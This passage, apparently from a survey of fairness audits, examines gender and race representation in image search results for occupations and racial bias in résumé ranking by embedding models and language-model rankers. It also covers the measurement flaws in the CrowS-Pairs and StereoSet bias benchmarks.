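Counting women also misses how the images portray them. Many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, which Kay and colleagues called the "sexy construction worker problem". Crowdworkers rated images that matched a job's majority gender as slightly more professional and less inappropriate than the others. An engine could therefore match the workforce figures exactly and still return pictures unsuitable for illustrating the job.

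### Plain and position-weighted shares

These audits mostly report a plain share of the images, which ignores their order. Suppose each image shows one person, and women make up 30 percent of an occupation but appear in 22 of the top 100 images and none of the first ten. The plain share is 22 percent, 8 percentage points below women's share of the occupation.

The position-weighted share is women's exposure divided by the total exposure of all images. With the usual logarithmic weights, the total is 20.9 for 100 images. The share depends on where the women appear in the other 90 places.

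| Ranks of the 22 images of women | Plain share | Position-weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 11 to 100 | 22% | 19% |
| All in 11 to 32 | 22% | 24% |
| All in 79 to 100 | 22% | 16% |

In the middle row, the weighted share is higher than the plain one even though the first ten images all show men. This is because the logarithmic curve falls slowly, and the first ten places carry only 22 percent of the weight in a list of 100. An auditor who thinks users rarely scroll should therefore lower the cut-off as well as weighting by rank. If the women are spread evenly, a cut-off of 20 would include two of them, giving a plain share of 10 percent and a weighted share of 7 percent, and a cut-off of ten would make both shares zero.

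A shortfall of women in the results for one occupation is weak evidence of bias, because it can arise by chance. If an engine drew 100 images at random from a workforce with 30 percent women, it would show 22 women or fewer about 5 percent of the time. If 22 of the 100 images showed women and the engine ordered them all at random, the first ten would all show men about 7 percent of the time. A consistent shortfall across dozens of occupations is much harder to explain by chance.

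Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) used image-recognition software to label the results for 105 occupations and found that women appeared lower on the page than men for many of the jobs.

### Later audits, and the extension to race

In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with workforce figures for 2020 and added race. For an occupation with 50 percent women, they found that women made up 42 percent of the people in the images. For an occupation with 22 percent people of colour, the figure in the images was 16 percent.

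The gender gap is larger in percentage points (8 against 6), but the race gap is larger in proportion. The share of women was 16 percent lower in the images than in the workforce, and the share of people of colour was 27 percent lower. The 22 percent baseline for people of colour matches the US workforce as a whole. It presumably counts white Hispanic people as white, because BLS records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. An auditor who counted all Hispanic workers as people of colour would need a higher baseline and would have to relabel the images to match.

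Metaxa and colleagues found that the gender figures had improved little since the earlier audit. They describe the interval as half a decade, but the older images date from 2013, so it was probably closer to seven years. The table compares the main audits of Google Images, with some shares calculated from the published results.

| Audit | Date | Women in images | Women in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
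| Kay and colleagues | Images from July 2013 | 43.5% | 50% (modelled) |
| Pew Research Center | Published 2018 | 40% | 46% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Workforce figures for 2020 | 42% | 50% (modelled) |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Images from August 2020 | 42.5% | 46% |

The last row comes from the largest of these studies, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), which collected the top 100 images for 3,495 occupations and social roles and could match 685 of the occupations to BLS figures. Its gap of 3.5 points does not necessarily show progress, because it is an average over all kinds of jobs, while the modelled figures describe a job with equal numbers of men and women, where the same bias produces the widest gap. For example, a bias that lowers 50 percent to 43.5 would lower 10 percent to about 8.

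Celis and Keswani's *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) is more encouraging. They repeated the searches for the original 96 occupations and found a larger share of women than in 2013, although about 70 percent of the images still showed the gender that dominates the job. The 70 percent figure is hard to interpret without workforce data, because an engine that exactly matched a segregated workforce would also show the majority gender most of the time.

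The evidence for exaggerated stereotypes has weakened. HR Dive reported that in Pew's data, at least 80 percent of workers were of one gender in 38 percent of the jobs, but only 21 percent of the image searches were that lopsided. The results made jobs look more mixed than they are. Some of this difference could come from labelling errors, which pull every share towards the middle. If software mislabels one face in ten, a set of images that is 85 percent men will appear to be 78 percent men and fall below the 80 percent line.

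So women were still under-represented in 2020, by a margin that had not clearly shrunk since 2013. It is harder to say how the engines perform now. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) matched 867 social categories to census data, but it reused the Google images from August 2020. It found that the women in the images looked younger than the men, although women and men in the US workforce do not differ systematically in age.

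### Searching for "person" in 52 countries

Job titles are awkward queries in languages where they are gendered. A Spanish speaker has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora", and either choice specifies which gender the engine should show. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, avoided this by searching Google Images for the local word for "person", which in Spanish is "persona" regardless of the person's gender.

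The researchers used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and cleared the browser history between searches. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis counted the men and women in the first 100 images. The procedure worked for 37 countries in August 2021, and a different assistant repeated it for 52 countries in November.

Searches in countries with greater gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index, returned a higher share of men. The correlation was 0.47 in August and 0.50 in November, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. About 90 percent of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. In Belgium, around 70 percent were women.

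The correlation can't show what connects inequality with the results, which could be the ranking algorithm, the photographs available in each language or something else. Searches in countries that share a language may also return many of the same images, in which case the 52 countries provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would. The study's main strength is that the pattern held in both waves.

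### Live audits from 2025

Recent audits of live search have moved from occupations to other subjects. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined image searches before the Swiss federal elections of 2023. Women were 38.7 percent of the people shown in one wave of data collection and 39.1 percent in the other. The share of women in the images was only weakly correlated with the natural baseline, their share on the official candidate lists (r = 0.12, or about 1 percent of the variation). Even searches specifically for women candidates returned as many men as women.

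Newer occupation audits often test AI systems that generate depictions of people rather than search engines that retrieve them. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compared 1.5 million fictional workers written by language models with BLS figures. Its method comes from the image search audits, but its results are not evidence about search engines.

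Text search has had less attention. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, participants searched for descriptions of occupations, some in Google Images and others in Google News. The texts they picked were far less gendered than the images, because a text counted as neutral unless it used a gendered pronoun or name. How an auditor treats neutral documents therefore matters especially when comparing text with workforce figures.

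### What skewed results do to viewers

Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people eight images for each occupation, varying the number of women, and asked for a new estimate. People's original estimates were quite accurate, and they mostly stuck to them. In the statistical model, a person's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.80 and the share of women in the images had a weight of 0.07.

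Later papers often describe this as a shift of about 7 percent, which is easy to misread. The figure means that switching the results from all men to all women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points. Correcting the results in the invented example, from 22 percent women to 30, would raise it by about half a point. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but participants gave their second estimates right after seeing the images, so the experiment can't show whether even the small effect lasts.

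Images have much more influence when people know nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans mock image search results for chandlers, drapers, perukers and lapidaries. The people pictured were 90 percent men for some of these jobs, and equal numbers of men and women for others. Afterwards, participants named a woman as the more likely job holder in 31 percent of answers about jobs with mostly male images, compared with 58 percent for jobs with balanced images. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39 percent of the time after mostly male results and 64 percent after balanced ones.

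Those effects are large, but participants had to choose between two strangers for an obscure job. Most people already have an idea of who becomes a nurse or an engineer, so the earlier experiment is probably a better guide for such jobs. Children may have fewer of these preconceptions, which would make them more like the participants who had never heard of a peruker.

Experiments with live searches have found smaller effects. In the 2024 study, 423 people each looked up 22 occupations and then rated how strongly they associated each one with a gender. Those who searched for images gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than those who searched for text, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In the 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, people who picked a picture of a woman for a job gave lower estimates of its workers' age than people who picked a picture of a man, by 5.5 years on average.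 But participants chose the pictures themselves, so those who already imagined a young woman may have looked for one.

Skewed results may also affect whether people can see themselves in a job. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the experiment by Metaxa and colleagues, changing the gender and race of the people shown affected participants' interest in an occupation, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued there. An audit limited to estimates of the workforce would miss this kind of harm.

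Users may also help keep the results skewed. When Kay and colleagues asked people to choose an image for a business presentation, they tended to choose one that fitted the occupation's gender stereotype, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional the image looked. According to their model, the odds of choosing an image roughly double if the pictured person's gender makes up 90 percent of the occupation instead of 10 percent. A search engine that learns from clicks could pick up this preference.

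### Which baseline is fair?

Van der Linden and colleagues called workforce figures a descriptive baseline, not an ideal. Kay and colleagues set out the options for designers, including results that match reality and results that are balanced, but declined to choose between them.

The best argument for using current workforce shares as the baseline is accuracy. Someone who searches for an occupation may want to know who does it, and a page with equal numbers of men and women would mislead them if 90 percent of the workers are men. This baseline also lets an auditor separate the gender imbalance the search engine adds from the imbalance already in the workforce. If the images show a smaller share of women than the occupation has, the gap can't be defended as a reflection of reality.

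Supporters of equal shares reply that past discrimination helped to produce today's workforce. A search engine that copies it shows each new generation the same picture of who belongs in which job. Most people who search for a picture of an engineer also need one that looks competent rather than a statistical sample of the workforce, and a woman can illustrate the job as well as a man can. Users may find results with equal shares worse at first, since participants rated pages higher when they matched the stereotype.

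World figures make sense because the query usually names no country and people everywhere use the same few engines, so there is no particular reason to judge results shown to a user in Nairobi against US figures. But labour statistics are less complete in some countries than in others, and a world average may not match any actual country. National figures are easier to defend when the engine adapts its results to the user's location. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), an audit of image generators, used both a US and a global baseline.

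In the invented example, women make up 22 percent of the results, which is 28 points below equal shares and 8 points below their share of the occupation nationally. If women held only 15 percent of these jobs worldwide, the same page would over-represent them by 7 points against that baseline. Auditors can report more than one comparison. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), for example, used both workforce shares and equal shares. The national workforce is the most useful of the three baselines for testing a claim that an engine distorts reality, but it is a poor test of whether the results are good for the people who see them.

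An auditor who uses workforce shares as the baseline still has to match each query to an official category. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), another audit of image generators, gives "cleaner" a baseline of 46 percent women. That is an average of the BLS figures for janitors and building cleaners (about 29 percent women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). A page with 46 percent women would match the average, but it would show too many women for the first category and too few for the second.

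Some jobs have no baseline because BLS doesn't publish gender shares for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found published shares for only eight of its 11 occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the racial categories overlap and can add up to more than 100 percent, and that the BLS tables have no figures for non-binary people or for combinations such as Black women.

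### What the labels record

The two sides of an occupation audit measure slightly different things, because workforce surveys record how people describe themselves and image labels record how strangers perceive them. *FACET* (2023), a dataset for testing computer vision, labels "perceived gender presentation" on the grounds that nobody can determine gender from an image alone. For gender the difference is probably small on average, but image labels leave out non-binary people almost entirely. Guilbeault and colleagues let their 6,392 coders choose "non-binary", but the coders did so in only 2 percent of judgements, which the main analysis excluded.

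Agreement between coders looks good in that study, although the published figures seem inconsistent. All three coders agreed on 91 percent of the images, so Gwet's AC1, the chance-corrected measure they used, should be at least 0.88, but the paper reports 0.48. The two figures may cover different sets of labels, which is worth checking before reusing the data.

Race is harder to audit, so some auditors label skin tone instead, since it is at least visible. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how Celis and Keswani had crowd workers place the main person in each image on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. *FACET* cites evidence that this scale is unreliable for images and uses the ten-tone Monk scale instead. It also warns that lighting changes how skin looks and that skin tone is not a proxy for race. The BLS tables of workers by occupation give race but not skin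 tone, so auditors cannot compare skin tone labels with them. Gleason and colleagues compared gender and age with census figures but, lacking such figures for skin tone, could report only that the most common tone on Google and Bing was the second lightest of the ten.

### Place, language, date and user

A live search engine's results vary by place and time. Vlasceanu and Amodio collected results for 30 countries in both August and November, and the two sets correlated at only 0.60. A ranking of countries from a single day would therefore be unreliable. The pattern over many queries seems steadier. Guilbeault and colleagues collected their main data in New York and got similar results from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto.

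An auditor can separate these influences by fixing all but one of them. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of how Google portrays Holocaust victims, ran searches from 35 locations in each country's official languages. The researchers checked that the VPN address matched the intended country and cleaned the browser after every query. This removes most personalisation, but it produces the results that a user without a history would see, and few real users have no history. Earlier research found that user profiles have a limited effect on ordinary Google results, but Gleason and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds for images.

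Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that they focused heavily on Western countries, particularly the United States, and on English. A search engine can use the same algorithm everywhere and still return different people in different countries or languages, because it has different pages to choose from.

Occupations are also only a small part of what people search for. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches from a panel of US residents. After they removed searches for particular people, searches that already named a group, and searches that returned few people or unsafe images, 1,481 remained, or about 3 percent. Over 30 percent of those were about fashion. Job titles are convenient for auditors because labour statistics provide a baseline, but most users will encounter any skew in image search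 in other kinds of searches.

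## Race in rankings of job candidates and in language-model rankers

Few passages on the web state a person's race, but résumés include names, and many American names suggest a person's race. Auditors of hiring systems put different names on otherwise identical résumés, use a job description as the query, and compare how often each racial group's résumés rank at the top. Because the ranked items stand for applicants, these audits measure allocation (who gets an opportunity) rather than representation.

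Economists developed the method to study human employers, and audits now apply it to rankers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which résumés with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

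### Selection rates and exposure

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who make the shortlist, such as the top five. The selection-rate difference is one group's rate minus the other's. US employment guidelines use a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group rate.

Neither figure takes account of order within the shortlist. The exposure ratio does, by comparing the average exposure of each group's candidates:

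$$\text{exposure ratio} = \frac{E_A / n_A}{E_B / n_B}$$

Here *E_A* is the total exposure of group *A*, *n_A* is the number of candidates in it, and *E_B* and *n_B* are the corresponding values for group *B*. A ratio of 1 means that candidates in the two groups get the same exposure on average.

Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for a job, six of them white and four Black, and the ranker orders them as follows.

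| | White candidates | Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 9, 10 |
| In the top five | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Total exposure | 3.14 | 1.41 |
| Average exposure | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The selection rates are equal, so the list passes the four-fifths rule. But the exposure ratio is 0.35 / 0.52 = 0.67, so the average Black candidate gets a third less exposure than the average white one. An employer who interviews all five people on the shortlist treats the groups alike, but one who starts at the top and hires after three interviews never meets a Black candidate. The exposure gap in a single list like this could be due to chance.

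Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, found in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that the two kinds of measure can disagree in practice. They used language models to write 100 candidate profiles for five jobs, and added signals of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability, but not race. Each signal left the shortlists within the tolerance they had set, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave a borderline result. One of their borderline findings was for the neutral version of the profiles, so chance must explain some of these findings.

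### Résumé retrieval with embedding models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the best-known audit of race in résumé ranking. Wilson and Caliskan tested three bi-encoder text-embedding models (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral), all built on the language model Mistral-7B.

The researchers took 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They added a name to the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each combination of race and gender. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés with the most similar vectors and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally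 often. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests per comparison.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
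| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of tests, not applicants, so the first row means that white names had a significant lead in 85.1 percent of tests, though the lead in any one test could be small. The row's percentages don't fit the stated 27 tests, since 8.6 percent of 27 is 2.3, which isn't a whole number. They would roughly fit 81 tests, perhaps 27 at each of three cut-offs.

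The last four rows show the intersectional analysis, which compares combinations of race and gender. White men were ahead of Black men in every test, but white women were ahead of Black women in fewer than half. An audit of race alone would have averaged these two results and understated the disadvantage of Black men.

The intersectional results also cast doubt on the finding that the models prefer men. Men were ahead of women in 14 of the 27 overall tests, but within the same race they had a significant lead in only five tests among white names and four among Black names. In at least five of the 14 tests, therefore, men had no significant lead within either race. This could be because the overall tests include more résumés and can detect smaller gaps. But women were ahead more often than men in both same-race comparisons.

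The amount of other text on the résumé mattered too. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, white names were ahead in 62.9 percent of tests and Black names in 33.3 percent. The white advantage was less consistent than with the full résumés, although we might expect it to grow when the name makes up more of the document.

### What a name signals besides race

A name can also suggest a person's age, social class or region, and some names are much more common than others. Wilson and Caliskan tested whether how common a name is affected the results. In their main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of web text, roughly matching the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When they switched to white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead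 in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

The better version depends on the audit's purpose. If Black applicants really do have rarer names, a ranker that favours common names will disadvantage them, and the first version measures that harm. But it can't show that the models respond to race itself, and the second version suggests that much of the white advantage came from white applicants' names being more common. Name frequency can't explain the gap between Black women and Black men, because their names were about equally common in the main experiment.

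Matching names by frequency creates other problems. The white women's names included "May" and "Hope", whose counts presumably include the month and the ordinary word, so they are rarer as names than they appear. White names that are as rare as distinctively Black ones may also be old-fashioned. The matched set includes "Wilbert" and "Bennie", so the researchers may have introduced a difference in the candidates' apparent age when they removed the difference in frequency. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both candidates in a pair the same stated age. Class is harder to control, but an auditor could choose names whose bearers had similarly educated parents, if birth records include that information.

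Researchers usually pick names that signal race strongly. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from an earlier study, which drew on mortgage data and on voter records from six Southern states. At least 90 percent of the people with each name belonged to one racial group, and very rare names were excluded. But many Black Americans have names that are also common among white people, and a ranker may treat these applicants differently from those called Latisha or Demetrius.

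### Separating race from sensitivity to any name

A ranker may also score individual names high or low for reasons unrelated to the group. The chi-square test counts each combination of résumé and name as separate evidence, although the same few names appear on every résumé. If a model happens to give "Stacy" a high score, that name can add to the white total hundreds of times.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, controlled for this problem by also replacing names with others from the same group. They used 100 first names per group and tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. For each job posting, they took the top five résumés, changed the name on each, and checked whether the résumé was still in the top five. On average, 46 percent dropped out when the new name suggested a different race or gender, but a new name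 from the same group had a very similar effect.

Most of this displacement is therefore not evidence of racial bias. Part of it is unavoidable, since a résumé chosen for being at the top has more room to fall than to rise, and almost any change can push it down, even a change in formatting. When the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces, Mistral's model dropped 73 percent of its top five.

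In three of the four models, résumés were more likely to drop out when a Black name replaced a white one than when a white name replaced a Black one. Mistral's model did the opposite. The researchers then added awards, clubs and volunteering that reflected the candidate's background. This raised the dropout rate by 16 points for changes from white to Black, but by only 3 points for changes from Black to white. Sensitivity to names in general can't easily explain that difference, but the added text might, since a language model wrote it and may have described more impressive activities for some groups.

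The four models also favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group in the top 10 percent of résumés for 48 percent of job postings. With Mistral's, they were the largest group for only 5 percent, and white men were the largest for 73 percent. Wilson and Caliskan were unlikely to find such variety because their three models were built on the same base.

Seshadri and colleagues also showed that the share of significant tests depends heavily on how an auditor combines the data. It was 3.7 percent when they tested each job posting separately and 30.7 percent when they pooled the postings for each occupation, a difference they attribute mainly to the sensitivity of the test. Wilson and Caliskan must also have combined many job descriptions in each test, since their 27 tests covered 571 descriptions. The selection-rate difference is therefore a better measure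 for comparing studies, because it doesn't grow with sample size alone.

### Other languages and newer embedding models

Race audits mostly use English text and American racial categories, often only Black and white. An audit in France or Brazil would need different groups and names, and might find that the same model behaves differently.

The effect of gender on a candidate's rank can depend heavily on the language of the profile. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 embedding models on invented freelancer profiles in five languages. They made male and female versions of 669 profiles and ranked each version against the same competitors. In English, where the versions differed by only a few pronouns, the average difference in rank was less than half a position for every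 model. In French, where job titles and adjectives also change with gender, the average ranged from 106 to 525 positions across the models.

Most of those shifts happened far below the part of the list a recruiter would read, but some affected the top. With the base version of E5 in French, both versions of a profile reached the top ten in only 20 percent of the cases where at least one did. The male version nearly always had the advantage. The most accurate model for detailed project descriptions, the large second version of Arctic Embed, showed little preference for either gender, so accuracy and fairness didn't conflict here.

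Jouanneau and colleagues leave names and ethnicity to future work, but their design would improve a race audit. Unlike Wilson and Caliskan, they graded how well each profile suited each job, so an auditor using this design could report search quality alongside bias. A language model assigned the grades, which agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

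### Language models as rankers

A language model can compare candidates directly instead of turning them into vectors. *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to test such rankers. In a listwise test, the model orders a whole list and the auditor compares the groups' exposure. In a pairwise test, the model chooses between two items, one from each group, and the auditor counts how often each group is chosen. The study used data from the TREC Fair Ranking Track and tested for bias by gender and geographic location, not race. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* cites it as evidence that language models can show demographic bias when they rank.

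*A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) changes the stated attributes of the user and checks whether the model still ranks the same items in the same order. Like the health questions in African American Language, this tests how a ranker treats its users rather than the people it ranks.

Both listwise and pairwise tests have to control for order effects, because a language model's choice can depend on which item comes first. Suppose a model always picks the first of two résumés. If the white candidate always comes first, the model will pick the white candidate 100 percent of the time and appear to favor white candidates. If the auditor runs every pair in both orders, that rate falls to 50 percent, which shows no preference. For longer lists, the auditor can shuffle the order many times and average the results.

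*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies of racial bias in how language models rank job candidates. It gave five models batches of five résumés, each résumé with signals of a different racial group. The table shows each group's average rank, where 1 is the top and a model that favored no group would give each an average of about 3.

| Model | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Native American |
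|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured Black candidates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured white ones, but all five models ranked Native American candidates last. This could be a real bias or an order effect, because Wen and colleagues don't mention shuffling the résumés when they describe the ranking test. If the Native American candidate always came last in the prompt, a general preference for earlier résumés would give the same result. The five résumés also came from different people, so their quality may have differed.

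The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini's average for Black candidates as 1.3, but only 1.7 fits, because a model's five averages must add up to 15. GPT-4o's averages for men and women (1.50 and 1.15) are unreliable because they add up to 2.65 instead of 3.

### The choice of comparison

Wen and colleagues also asked the models to score résumés one at a time, which avoids order effects. They report that Llama 3.3 70B was biased against Asian and Black candidates, who scored 0.36 and 0.35 points lower than the original résumés. But white candidates also scored 0.30 points lower than the originals. The gap between Black and white candidates was only 0.05 points, so most of the apparent penalty came from altering the résumé at all.

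*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found the same kind of effect when comparing résumés with and without names. Adding a name lowered scores from some models and raised scores from others. Gemini-fast, for example, gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. As with matched documents, comparing the named groups with each other is a better test of bias than comparing them with nameless résumés.

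### Newer models and a reversed gap

Gao and colleagues ran the largest recent test of the effect of race, using 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They gave each model one candidate's profile at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether the person should get a phone interview. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, approved white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

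Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on it. They also took the candidates' names from well-known discrimination experiments. Newer models may have learned from texts about those experiments that such names signal a test of racial bias, and they might be less careful with less famous names.

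The average gap also doesn't show how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the largest gap in favour of Black candidates, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 80 percent of those differences cancelled out between the races. As with the embedding models, most of the effect of changing a name had no consistent racial direction, but it could still lose an applicant an interview.

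These were yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how the same models would rank candidates. A model could accept two candidates and still always rank one above the other.

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), which did not cover race, tested six language-model re-rankers and found that they left the groups' exposure in the top ten close to that in the initial results. Rezk and colleagues cite a study by Jaenich and others which found that exposure depends more on whether a document is selected for re-ranking than on where the re-ranker places it. In hiring, an embedding model often makes that first selection, so an audit should test it as well as the language model.

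## Applying language-model fairness tests to ranking

Researchers who study bias in language models often use pairs of sentences instead of searches. Two well-known collections from 2020, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, are still in use. *DebiasRAG* (2026), for example, uses both to evaluate a system that retrieves text before it answers. Both tests measure the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, whereas a ranker estimates how relevant a document is to a query. An auditor of search might still want to borrow the pairs, because they already exist and 516 of those in CrowS-Pairs concern race, which the query sets for ranking audits don't cover.

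### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a set of sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. To make each pair, a crowd worker in the United States wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identify the group. One pair consists of "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. Five other workers checked each of the original 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained.

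The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model finds the more stereotypical sentence likelier, and the ideal is 50 percent. Nangia and colleagues tested masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. They hid one shared word at a time and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the right words:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

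Here *U* is the set of words that both sentences share, *U* with the subscript is that set without the hidden word *u*, and *M* is the set of words that identify the group. The model never has to predict the words in *M*. If it did, a sentence about John could score higher than one about Shaniqua just because "John" is the more common name.

| Model | All pairs | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
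| BERT-Base | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 64.1% | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 67.0% | 64.3% | 64.9% |

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, changed the description instead of the group and added a third option. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the opposite) and "fish" (unrelated). Half of the 16,995 tests work like this, and in the other half the options are whole sentences that might come next. The stereotype score is the percentage of tests in which the model favours the stereotype over its opposite, and again the ideal is 50. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. A third score combines them:

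$$\text{combined score} = \text{language score} \times \frac{\min(\text{stereotype score},\ 100 - \text{stereotype score})}{50}$$

| Model | Language score | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| BERT-base | 85.4 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

RoBERTa-base has a nearly ideal stereotype score, but it failed to reject the nonsense option almost a third of the time. Its balance may come partly from weak language ability, which the nonsense option was meant to reveal. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found that when debiasing improved scores on the two benchmarks, language modelling often got worse, so it was hard to tell whether a technique had reduced bias. CrowS-Pairs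 doesn't check for weak language ability, and neither does a ranking test that only counts which version ranks higher.

The 50 percent ideal is questionable for some of the sentences. Nadeem and colleagues give the example of a chef whose food could be "delicious" or "disgusting". Their ideal model would favour neither word, although most chefs' food is presumably closer to delicious.

### Flaws in the pairs

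Nangia and colleagues took 100 examples each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and asked five new workers whether each example was valid. The workers accepted 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62 percent of the StereoSet ones. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the CrowS-Pairs team ran the check itself.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) were much stricter. They read 100 examples of each kind and looked for anything that could stop a pair from measuring a stereotype.

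| Dataset | Accepted by crowd workers | Free of all flaws | Free of all but basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 80% | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, single sentences | 62% | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, following sentences | not tested | 0% | 9% |

The last column allows for problems such as typos and inconsistent grammar. The low figures are compatible with the crowd workers' judgments because the workers had a simpler task. They had to agree that a stereotype was present and on which sentence expressed it more strongly, and a pair can pass that check but still be a poor measurement.

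Some of the flaws are almost comic. One pair from CrowS-Pairs contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one, and the StereoSet example that gave the paper its title mentions Norwegian salmon in a test of racial bias. Other flaws are more serious. In "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money", a model may favour "poor" only because it fits the rest of the sentence. StereoSet compares "caring" with "mean" as descriptions of a mother, but the more harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and comparing two descriptions of a mother cannot detect it.

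Some pairs about race contain phrases like "little white Drew", which sound odd because writers seldom mention that somebody is white. A model may assign such phrases a low probability for that reason. Other pairs use names such as Tyrone and Jack to signal race, but Blodgett and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether those names do so reliably.

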